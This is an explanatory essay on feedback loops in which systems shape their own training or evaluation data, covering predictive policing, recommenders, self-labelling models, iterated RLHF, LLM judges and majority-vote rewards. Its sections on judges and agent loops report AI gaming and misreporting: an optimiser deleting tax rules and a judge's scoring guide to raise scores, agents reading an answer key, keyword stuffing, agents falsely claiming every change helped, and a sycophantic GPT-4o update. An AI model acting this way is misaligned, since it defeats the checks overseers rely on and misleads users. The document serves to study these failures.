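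The correction throws away most of the data in this example. Weighting each record by the inverse of the chance of a patrol would avoid that, and survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely to be sampled than others. Neither version works for a district with no chance of a patrol, because there are no discoveries to correct. This matters for PredPol, the software that Ensign and colleagues study, because it sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions, while their correction relies on officers choosing areas at random in proportion to the predictions.

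The correction also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers in A stop more people and therefore record twice as many crimes per visit, the corrected data will show twice as much crime in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work without this assumption.

### What the Oakland simulations establish

Ensign and colleagues tested their urn model with estimates of daily drug crime in Oakland. The true rates would justify sending 57% of patrols to the busier of the two districts, but the model converged on sending all of them there. In another simulation, which used PredPol's own prediction method, the patrol shares varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the correct split. With the correction, the shares fluctuated around the correct split.

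These simulations don't establish that police patrols have caused a runaway feedback loop in any real city. The 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which Ensign and colleagues cite as empirical evidence of the effect, was also a simulation. Lum and Isaac simulated Oakland using PredPol to find drug crime, and they estimated where drug users lived from public health data.

Drug crime may be close to the worst case for the software, because police mostly discover it by being present, whereas burglary victims can report the crime wherever the patrols are. Ensign and colleagues extend the urn model to include reports from residents, and their formula partly supports this view. If reports and discoveries get equal weight and residents report crime at its true rate, the busier Oakland district gets 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%, a much smaller error than sending every patrol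 there.

The critics can reply that residents don't report crime evenly, so a system that relied on reports would inherit those differences. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and adding many reports to their PredPol simulation didn't remove the problem. To settle the question for a real deployment, researchers would need a record of where the software sent officers and a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims.

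### Recommendations and the clicks they produce

A recommender system gets clicks or ratings only for the items it displays. Suppose a reader would click on 12% of science articles and 10% of cooking articles, but the first few science articles were dull and the system now estimates 5% for science. If it always shows the topic with the higher estimate, it will show only cooking, so its estimate for cooking will become very accurate while its estimate for science stays at 5%.

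Simulations have produced several versions of this failure. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) summarises work in which recommenders that ignored how they had selected their data never reached correct estimates, however much data they collected. In other simulations, recommendations to different users became more alike, or popular items crowded out the rest.

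Recommendations may also change what people like, which would change the target along with the evidence. Dean and Morgenstern model a reader whose preferences move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Suppose the system keeps recommending an item that the reader initially likes at 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each recommendation adds a tenth of the current liking before the scale is readjusted. The reader's liking rises to 0.25 after 10 recommendations, 0.74 after 25 and almost 1 after 50.

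In this model, the system can therefore get high ratings almost effortlessly by repeating any item the reader doesn't initially dislike. The ratings are sincere, so an audit of satisfaction wouldn't reveal a problem. But on the same scale, the similarity between the reader's final and original tastes is only 0.18. Dean and Morgenstern design a method that mixes items to keep tastes roughly where they started.

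The model leaves out boredom, which would work in the opposite direction. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, and a system could detect this from falling ratings. Their results are mathematical, so they don't measure how far real recommenders shift people's tastes.

### Models that label their own training data

An evaluator can also add to its own evidence. Suppose people use an image model to tag photos and post them online, and its developer later trains the next version on those photos. The model has then produced some of the labels in the training data, though the photos are the same as they would have been without it.

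Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, ask when a model that labels some of its own future data amplifies a bias. They imagine photos of female healthcare workers that don't reveal the person's job. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors. The most accurate model labels everyone a nurse and is right 67% of the time. If it labels 80% of the new photos and people label the rest correctly, it will agree with 93% of the new labels, so a test on the new data would suggest that its accuracy had improved when it hadn't.

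A model that labels a random two thirds as nurses would keep the original proportions. It would be right only 56% of the time, so stability reduces accuracy somewhat here. It also wouldn't remove any bias in the original labels.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method "consistently calibrated" if the bias in a model's output is close to the bias in its training data. This differs from ordinary calibration, which compares forecasts with outcomes. Let δ be the largest expected difference between the two biases, and suppose each round adds m labels from people and k from the model. Then the total amplification never exceeds

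δ × (m + k)/m.

The formula follows from assuming that the bias has settled at b above its original level. The model's labels make up k/(m + k) of the new data, so the data are biased by b × k/(m + k). Training adds at most δ, so the largest possible b solves b = b × k/(m + k) + δ. If people supply half the new labels, the bias can grow by at most 2δ. If they supply a fifth, the limit is 5δ, and if they supply none, there is no limit.

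The experiments were mostly consistent with this. In an image-classification test where half the pictures were dogs, the model's share of "dog" labels rose by only 0.8 percentage points after 90 rounds with 80% model labels. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points because the dataset had grown, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase in bias. In a second test, the model described people in photos of activities such as cooking. About 70% of the people in the selected categories were labelled female in the original data, but the first model already labelled 90% female. After 16 rounds with 80% model labels, that share had risen to 97%.

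The results for language models depended on how the text was generated. Taori and Hashimoto used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and counted quotation marks as a simple measure of repetitive text. When the model sampled words roughly in proportion to their probabilities, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can give too low a value.

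Training the second version until it nearly memorised its data reduced the final average to 0.8. But it also made the model far worse at predicting new text, so this works better as a test of the theory than as a remedy.

In a recent preprint, *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar loop without retraining. They had language models answer questions by consulting notes, then added each answer to the notes. As in Ensign and colleagues' urn, records led to more records of the same kind. Most runs ended with notes that were either mostly true or almost entirely false.

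The exact rates are uncertain. The preprint gives two different figures, 85% and 79%, for how often the largest models' notes ended up mostly false, and the results changed substantially when the models retrieved the most relevant notes instead of random ones. Chen and colleagues also tested a check that developers might use, which admitted a new note only if it was consistent with the existing ones. Since most of the existing notes were already false, the check favoured false new notes and raised the share of false notes to about 99% for every model.

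## Reward models and AI judges updated on behaviour they shaped

The consistency check that Chen and colleagues tested failed because it compared each new note with notes the same model had already written. A developer can avoid this by asking people to judge the new outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models to give answers people prefer, relies on such judgements. One round has three steps:

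1. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher.

The reward model uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one people will choose. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that people will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

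The reward model learns only from answers like those in step 1, but step 3 moves the policy towards different ones. Some of these new answers score well because of the reward model's errors. For example, if the reward model gives too much credit for length, the policy may learn to pad its answers. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the original, which limits the problem without removing it.

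Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the over-optimisation of reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training continued, the score from the learned reward model kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Iterated RLHF repeats all three steps with the latest policy, so the next reward model learns from the answers that exploited the previous one.

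### Four rounds with a simulated judge

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether repeated rounds of training cure over-optimisation. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. In each round, the gold model compared pairs of the policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters learned from those comparisons, and the policy trained on the new model's scores for 6,000 steps. Almost every configuration ran for four rounds with eight random seeds.

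| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Latest round only, equal samples from all rounds, or everything so far | Using everything worked best |
| Reward given to the policy | Latest reward model, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Policy at the start of each round | The original, the latest, or a blend | The original was most reliable |

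In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original policy kept a positive gold score even at that distance, regardless of how the researchers combined the comparisons. The gap between the learned and gold scores had also narrowed.

Fresh comparisons helped even without more data. The version trained only on the latest round still learned from 1,000 instructions, yet it avoided the collapse. Training on all rounds worked better, but by the fourth round it took four times as much data. Sampling equally from all rounds, which kept the total constant, worked only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Old comparisons therefore seem to help mainly by adding data.

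Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in the fourth. In every round, the distributions of learned and gold scores also diverged again as the policy moved far beyond the data. Average scores only partly showed this difference.

A policy that had already gone wrong was hard to correct. When training continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model kept learning from new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied during prolonged training. Blending the latest policy with an earlier starting point improved the average but didn't fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy avoids the problem but discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

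Larger reward models changed some of these comparisons. With 160 million parameters, by the fourth round, using the average or lowest score from all the reward models gave results close to those from pooling the data. The experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen with commercial-sized models.

The gold judge also never changed, and its labels were correct by definition. The results are good evidence that repetition can repair a reward model when a fixed, independent judge labels the new answers. Human judges, however, may make systematic mistakes or change their minds because of the answers they read.

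### Why the convergence theorem doesn't carry over

Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF is a case of performative prediction. The reward model, like the bank's credit model in the earlier examples, affects the data it is later trained on. It determines what the policy learns, and the policy determines which answers the judges compare next. A reward model is performatively stable if another round of RLHF returns the same model.

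The convergence theorem requires the data to change gradually with the model. As in the route-planning example, reinforcement learning can break this condition.

Suppose the original policy gives answers A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A 0.01 higher. A policy that maximises the score will always give A. If retraining the reward model then puts B ahead by 0.01, the policy will switch entirely to B.

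The penalty for moving away from the original policy softens this switch. If the penalty has weight w, the policy with the highest total reward produces A rather than B with odds of e^(0.01/w) to 1 before retraining, and the odds reverse afterwards. With w = 0.1, it produces A 52.5% of the time before retraining and 47.5% afterwards. But the experiment used a weight of 0.0001, which makes the odds e¹⁰⁰ to 1, so the switch would be practically complete. Real training usually stops short of the best policy, so the switch may be smaller, but a penalty this weak can't guarantee that. A much stronger penalty could, but it would also prevent many improvements.

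Reward models are also neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. And if each round starts from the latest policy, the data depend on the training history as well as the current reward model, so the same reward model can lead to different answers.

Iterated RLHF may still reach a stable reward model, but stability wouldn't prove the model right. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a stable reward model wouldn't be over-optimised, which seems too strong. If a policy always gives nearly the same answer to a question, the judges only compare near-copies of that answer. A much better answer could have a wrongly low score, and retraining would never correct it. A lender that refuses a whole group of applicants has the same problem, because it never sees whether they would have repaid.

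### The optimiser that deleted the tax rules

Many developers use language models as judges because human judgements are slow and expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automated improvement loops, mostly for reviewing contracts. In these loops, one language model (the optimiser) rewrites the instructions of another (the agent). The agent works through test cases, a judge compares its answers with reference labels, and the loop keeps the instructions that score best.

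The labels came from human contract reviewers, but the program that imported them had a bug. If a record lacked a particular piece of text, the program labelled the contract as compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses its jurisdiction required, and the program labelled it compliant.

The agent correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge compared this report with the label and counted it as a false alarm. The optimiser then tried to fix the false alarm by deleting the tax rules from the agent's instructions. This improved the agent's score but made the agent worse at reviewing contracts. Wahi gives no figures for either change.

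A more capable judge might not have helped, because this one had applied the label correctly. Repeating the test would have shown the same improvement, so someone needed to read the contract or the reviewer's original comment.

The judge and the software around it failed in other ways too:

- An optimiser working on a judge of code quality replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the software silently entered 3 out of 5 for everything. This brought the average error down from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken instructions as the best.
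- Another optimiser found that the judge favoured certain keywords and told the agent to include them in every explanation. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.
- Agents with access to stored files found the answer key and passed all 47 cases in one test. Without that access, the pass rate was 68.1%.

The cheating in the last example came to light by accident. One of the 47 cases required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, a result no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

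Wahi's main remedy is to let fixed rules override the AI reviewer that approves changes to the instructions, and to rerun the tests after each change. Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the AI reviewer and then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. But the rerun uses the same labels, so the deletion of the tax rules could still pass.

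Rewriting its scoring guide did little to improve the judge. Making it write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 of 54 code repositories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%), compared with 25 for the original judge. Each figure comes from a single run, and a model calibrated on human scores supplied the reference scores for 39 of the repositories. The improvement is plausible but needs repeating.

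Wahi's report shows that these failures can occur in working systems, but it can't show how common they are, because all the examples come from one family of models on private systems and most of the test sets contained fewer than 20 cases.

### Three ways of deciding whether a change helped

Open-ended work often has no reference labels. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an AI agent to improve a website so that more simulated visitors would sign up. A visitor's chance of signing up depended on whether the page had a clear button or link to click, the size of the page, the amount of text, and the number of sign-up steps. The agent had no access to the simulator.

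The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. The first accepted the agent's claim that the change was an improvement. In the second, a stronger language model read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts, and was told to reject anything that lacked evidence. The third used an external evaluator that kept a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. The researchers ran each method three times, with six changes per run.

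| Who decided | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected | Average peak sign-ups | Average final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External evaluator | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Sign-ups started at an average of 33.3. The agent claimed that all 54 changes were improvements, but 30 of them did not raise sign-ups. In one run that relied on these claims, three good changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added popular marketing features, including a customer testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91, although the loop's record listed six improvements in a row.

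The external evaluator had a perfect record because it used the same sign-up count that the researchers used to grade it, so only the results for the other two methods are informative. The stronger model was stricter than the agent and rejected six of the ten unhelpful changes, but it also rejected three of the eight helpful ones. With so few decisions, chance could easily explain the difference between those rejection rates.

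A second task suggests that the stronger model had struggled because it lacked information. In this task the website had to meet five written requirements, and the model, which could check all of them by reading the files, made no mistakes. The agent's own claims were still unreliable, and half of the changes accepted because of those claims achieved nothing.

Park and Choi changed their main measure after drafting the plan for the experiment. They had intended to count accepted changes that had exactly zero effect, a measure on which all three methods would have scored zero on the first task. They then also counted accepted changes that reduced sign-ups. The revised measure is more sensible, since a harmful change is worse than a useless one. They disclose the revision, but it makes the study exploratory.

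The size of the difference also depends on a formula the researchers wrote. If testimonials had attracted the simulated visitors, the stronger model's judgements might have looked much better. The study shows that an evaluator may miss an effect it can't observe, but three runs per method on an invented website aren't enough to estimate how often real evaluators do this.

One disputed decision also shows a limit of external evaluation. The agent removed a step that verified new users, and sign-ups rose by seven. The stronger model rejected the change because the extra sign-ups might be unverified, and the experiment counted this rejection as an error. If the website's owner wants real customers, the model may have been right. The external evaluator had independent evidence only about the number of sign-ups.

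### Mistakes that agents save and read again

In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, each run started with ten notes about an invented fact, such as a company's revenue. In nine of them, the researchers had planted the same false figure, which differed from the correct figure by one digit. At each of 150 steps, the model read eight notes chosen at random and added its own answer to the collection, and it never deleted any notes.

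Two runs of Gemma 3 27B ended very differently. In both, seven of the eight notes the model read at the first step were false. In one run it still answered with the true figure, and after 150 steps only 7% of the notes were false. In the other it repeated the false figure and never wrote the true one, so only one of the 160 notes was true at the end. An audit comparing this model's answers with its notes would have shown almost complete agreement.

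The researchers ran five models 44 times each. The share of runs that ended with mostly false notes ranged from 68% for Gemma to 100% for Qwen3 8B. In a smaller test of more capable models, all 20 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended this way.

Models could still sometimes find the true notes. When 90% of the notes were false, four models gave the true answer 18% of the time on average. With eight attempts, each using a new selection of notes, the true answer appeared at least once for 69% of questions. This would be little help to users who didn't already know the answer, because they couldn't tell which attempt was correct.

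Correcting the notes early worked best. The researchers added 15 verified notes at different times and counted how many of 15 runs still ended with mostly false notes:

| When the verified notes arrived | Runs ending mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the beginning | 3 of 15 |
| Evenly throughout | 5 of 15 |
| At the end | 6 of 15 |
| Never | 7 of 15 |

A repeat of the test with 220 runs per schedule gave the same order. Early corrections have more effect because they have fewer notes to outweigh and they change what the model writes afterwards. Marking a note's source helped only if the mark was also a clue to whether the note was true.

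This problem is worse for invented facts than for facts a model knows. Chen and colleagues also tested models on 36 real facts. When all eight notes contained the same falsehood, the models repeated it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. The study also measures only how planted errors spread, not how often an agent makes the first error.

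### When people's approval is the measure

Human feedback can mislead a developer even if the people giving it haven't changed. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The standard test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with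 the release.

The ratings and the user trial both measured whether people liked the model, so their agreement was weak evidence that its answers were good for people. The expert testers' impressions were less precise but more independent. OpenAI's account doesn't isolate how much each change contributed or show that the update altered what users wanted.

If an AI model changed what people wanted, even accurate ratings could be misleading. In Dean and Morgenstern's model of recommendations, repeated exposure strengthens people's initial likes and dislikes. Their model doesn't cover chatbots, but it illustrates the problem.

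Suppose the repeated item is a flattering style of answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, 60% of users initially rate it 0.1 and 40% rate it −0.1, so the average is 0.02. If tastes change as fast as in the earlier recommendation example, after 50 exposures the first group is close to 1, the second is close to −1, and the average is about 0.2. A developer would see a tenfold increase, although 40% of users now strongly dislike the style. If those users left, the average would rise to almost 1.

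A reward model retrained on the new ratings could predict them perfectly and still have lost track of its target, if the developer wanted to satisfy users' original preferences rather than their current ones.

Dean and Morgenstern's method for keeping people's preferences roughly where they started requires knowing their initial preferences. These are difficult to measure because people must see an item before rating it, and seeing it changes their preferences. The researchers give conditions under which a system can still work out the initial preferences from the ratings.

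Preserving those preferences isn't always desirable either. Someone who learns statistics from a chatbot may come to prefer more careful answers, and a system designed to keep preferences fixed would count this as a failure. To tell such learning apart from manipulation, we have to judge which influences people would endorse, and ratings collected after the change aren't enough to settle that.

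## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Changing tastes matter less in mathematics, where a correct answer stays correct whatever people think of it. Developers can train a language model on maths problems by rewarding answers that match an answer key. But answer keys cost money to write, and fewer people can write them as the problems get harder. A majority-vote reward removes the need for a key by using the model's own most common answer as the label. One round of training has four steps:

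1. The model attempts the same question several times, for example 16.
2. A program collects the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues published in 2025. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, from 66.4% to 85.2% on 500 competition problems. A problem counted as solved if the most common of the model's 64 answers was right.

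Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, compared the method with an ordinary answer key. They trained four models on maths problems and averaged their scores over seven tests of maths, coding and science:

| Model | Before training | Majority-vote reward | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 57.9% |
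| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.1% |

On average, the vote achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the answer key did.

### Why the vote confirms itself

Yang and colleagues analyse a single question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and η the learning rate. They assume the model is trained with GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, GRPO makes no update.

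Suppose the model makes three attempts per round. There are three cases:

- All three attempts agree, so nothing changes.
- Two are right and one is wrong. The right answer becomes the label, and the log-odds of the right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by (√2/3)η, or about 0.47η.
- One is right and two are wrong. The wrong answer becomes the label, and the log-odds fall by the same amount.

Two attempts out of three are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), and one out of three with probability 3p(1 − p)². Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by (√2/3)η gives an average change in the log-odds of √2 η p(1 − p)(2p − 1). A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p changes at the rate

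√2 η p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1).

At p = 0.6, 43.2% of groups have two right answers and 28.8% have one, so p rises at a rate of 0.0163η. At p = 0.4 these percentages swap, and p falls at the same rate. The sign of the rate depends only on the factor 2p − 1, so p goes to 1 if it starts above one half and to 0 if it starts below. Yang and colleagues prove that the same happens with any larger odd number of attempts.

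The reward can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Unanimous groups earn an average of 1 and split groups earn an average of 2/3, so the overall average is 1 − p(1 − p). This is 0.76 at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, and it rises to 1 along the same curve whether the model is learning the right answer or unlearning it. Both end states are also stable in the sense used for retraining, because unanimous groups produce no further updates.

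With an answer key, every split group would raise the log-odds of the right answer, and the formula would not include the factor 2p − 1. Rewarding the majority answer therefore raises those log-odds only a fifth as fast as using a key would when p = 0.6, and lowers them at that same rate when p = 0.4.

The threshold of one half comes from treating all wrong answers as a single answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the right answer is still the most common and will usually win.

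### Forecasting which answer wins

The formula describes the average change, but each update depends on a few random attempts, so early luck can decide the outcome, as in the urn model of police patrols. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often the answer in second place overtakes the leader.

In the simplest version of their model, each answer has its own parameter. When the step size is small and two answers start close together, the runner-up wins with the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds the leader's lead. The standard deviation of this noise is proportional to the square root of the step size. In one of their examples, with ten possible answers and eight attempts per round, the runner-up wins 30% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about half a standard deviation. Quartering the step size would halve the noise and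 reduce the runner-up's chance to about 15%. Training more slowly would therefore help the initial leader, whether or not that answer was correct.

In a real network, the answers share parameters, so training that makes an unpopular answer less likely can also make the leading answer less likely and let the runner-up win. When Hwang and colleagues ignored this effect, their formula matched the results only if they inflated the step size by a factor of 12 to 40. They therefore measured, before training, how strongly each answer's updates would affect the others, and used these measurements to simulate how the answers would compete.

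The researchers tested the forecasts on three models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions for each. Every question had ten options, and the model answered with a single letter. In most runs, they trained a model on one question until a letter reached 95% probability. To see whether a model would switch answers after settling on one, they kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps. The models settled on an answer for 1,792 questions and never later switched to another.

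The simulations were better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes at forecasting whether the initial leader would win. On runs whose outcome was uncertain in advance, the simulations for the largest language model had an average squared error of 0.117, compared with 0.183 for the fitted model. However, the simulations' forecast probabilities were too extreme for the two smaller language models and too cautious for the largest.

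These forecasts predict which answer will win, whether or not it is right. For the smallest Qwen model, 113 of the 500 questions had a wrong answer in the lead and the right one in second place, so the user would want the second answer to overtake the first. The experiments also don't cover answers that follow long reasoning.

### A model that answers 0

Problems can also spread from one question to the rest. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models with majority-vote rewards. Only a model specialised in maths kept its gains. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

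By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question. In a problem about preparing a sugar solution of a certain concentration with 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then answered 0. In another, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula before answering 0. Both attempts earned the full reward because all the other attempts had also ended in 0.

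The two-answer formula doesn't explain this collapse. It's very unlikely that 0 was originally the model's most common answer to the question about sugar. More plausibly, the model learned a behavior that makes its attempts agree on any question, and the behavior spread between questions because they share the model's parameters. An evaluator who compared the final answers to several unrelated questions would notice the problem without an answer key, but measuring agreement on each question separately would make the training look successful.

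Rahman and colleagues cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that long training on such rewards can produce early gains followed by collapse. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed late in training and Llama-3.1-8B declined steadily. At the end, both were about 22 percentage points less accurate on the 500 competition problems than the same models trained by another method. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, the gaps on these problems are only 2.0 and 4.6 points, so the scores in the table above seem to come from before the worst of the decline.

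### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

Voting on a single question can at most turn the model's most common answer into its only answer. Wilson and colleagues attribute this view to He and colleagues (2026), whose paper asks how far training without answer keys can scale. This effect alone could never raise a model whose majority answer was right on 66.4% of problems above 66.4%. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than that after training with TTRL, even on single attempts, so something it learned from some questions must have helped it with others.

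Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions. In their main experiment, a model makes 16 attempts at each of 256 questions before an update. Training sums the gradients from all the questions and moves the parameters, which the questions share, in the resulting direction.

A wrong vote changes one question's contribution. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The correct contributions point partly in the same direction, perhaps because careful reasoning helps with many problems, so in a large batch their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions.

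Let w be the share of votes that are wrong and B the number of questions. Let ρ_c be the average alignment between two questions' correct contributions, and ρ_e the average alignment between two errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Let R be the size of the part of the combined error that points away from the correct update, relative to that update. If individual errors are as large as individual correct contributions, then

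R² = w × [1 + (wB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_c].

Suppose 40% of the votes are wrong and ρ_c is 0.022, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for questions with a correct majority. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.25 for a batch of 256 questions and 0.08 for a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as aligned as the correct contributions, R is 0.44 for 256 questions and never falls below 0.4, however large the batch is.

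Their measurements support the first case. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated as the gradients from a random reward. Across five models, the expected updates from voting and from an answer key pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but to a first approximation the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

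To check that the pattern of errors matters more than their number, the researchers reversed some of the rewards from an answer key. When they reversed a random 20%, the expected update kept its direction. When they reversed the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, also 20% of the total, the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates fell from about 1 to 0.29. When they reversed 31% in this way, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved slightly away from the right answers.

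Most of these comparisons leave out questions on which all 16 attempts were right or all were wrong, because scoring with an answer key produces no update for them. But if all the attempts are wrong and the answers differ, voting still rewards one of the wrong answers. For the first batch, including every question raised R from 0.43 to 0.75. The estimated direction of the expected update changed by less than the margin of error, so a larger batch should still reduce the problem. But a single update was much noisier than the main figures suggest.

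The full training runs were also short and used only one model. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answers on the 500 competition problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with an answer key. The accuracy of single attempts rose much more, by 23.7 percentage points with voting and 26.2 with a key. Voting had therefore mostly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first try, as He and colleagues' view predicts. But after training with voting, 13 of 66 hard problems that had started with a wrong majority answer had a right one, about three times as many as chance changes in the samples would explain. None of the 66 was knowingly included in the training.

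### How the two results fit together

The formula for a single question covers the effect of that question's own votes on the update, while the argument about batches covers the effect of the other questions. At p = 0.4, the question's own votes pull p down at a rate of 0.0163η. If the other questions push p up by more than this, the model moves towards the right answer despite the wrong label. Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it, so the other questions can easily outweigh it.

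Hwang and colleagues also found that training on other questions at the same time can change which answer wins. When they trained a model on 64 questions at once, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained on each question alone. Their simulations had predicted 67% for training on all 64 together. These figures don't show how often the change was for the better.

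Other questions help only when there are many varied ones, so a model that trains on one question gets no such help. If a model returns to the same small set of questions hundreds of times, each question's own votes keep pulling it the same way, and these small pulls can add up. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail in this case, and also on misconceptions that affect many questions. Over nine consecutive steps, they found that errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would, though much more slowly than the correct contributions.

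Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of an error that many questions share, so a larger batch wouldn't cancel it. Rahman and colleagues observed a collapse that began after hundreds of steps, while Wilson and colleagues' main runs lasted only 26. So the early updates can be nearly as good as those from an answer key even if the method later fails.

### Votes from another model

A remedy has to bring in information that the model's own votes don't contain, or at least stop training on those votes before it does too much damage. In Co-RL, Yang and colleagues' method, two models attempt each question, and each is rewarded for matching the other's majority answer. The outside information comes from differences in how the models were built and what they learned.

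Model A now moves towards the right answer on a question whenever model B gets it right more than half the time, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues prove that if both learn at the same rate, they both end up right when their initial chances of being right add up to more than 1, and wrong when the sum is less than 1.

Suppose model A is right 90% of the time on a question and model B 20%. With three attempts each, B improves at a rate of 0.034η while A gets worse at only 0.009η, because A's attempts usually agree and so produce few updates. B passes 50% before A falls to 50%, and then both improve. If the two models have the opposite strengths on another question, both end up right on both questions. With self-voting, each would learn only the question it started out good at.

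Peer voting can also spread mistakes. If the chances were 60% and 20%, both models would end up wrong on both questions, while self-voting would leave each model right on one. In this symmetric setup, switching to peer votes adds as many starting points that lead both models to the wrong answer as to the right one. Peer voting therefore helps only if the model that favors the right answer tends to be confident enough to outweigh the other's mistake.

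In the experiments, it usually was. The researchers paired models from different families and gave one of each pair rephrased questions. Over the same four models and seven tests as before, the average score was 49.8%, compared with 47.9% for self-voting and 48.9% for an answer key. Another model's guesses are unlikely to be better labels than the correct answers, so differences of about a point may reflect something other than label quality. Training two models also takes twice the computation, but pairing kept its advantage over self-voting when the researchers trained both models separately with self-voting and combined their answers.

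Pairing similar models helps less because they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Before training, two samples from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer on 5.2% of 500 maths problems, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 1.8%. During training, pairs from the same family came to agree more often than pairs from different families, and improved less. Even models from different families may make the same errors because their training data is similar, and their agreement would then hide those errors.

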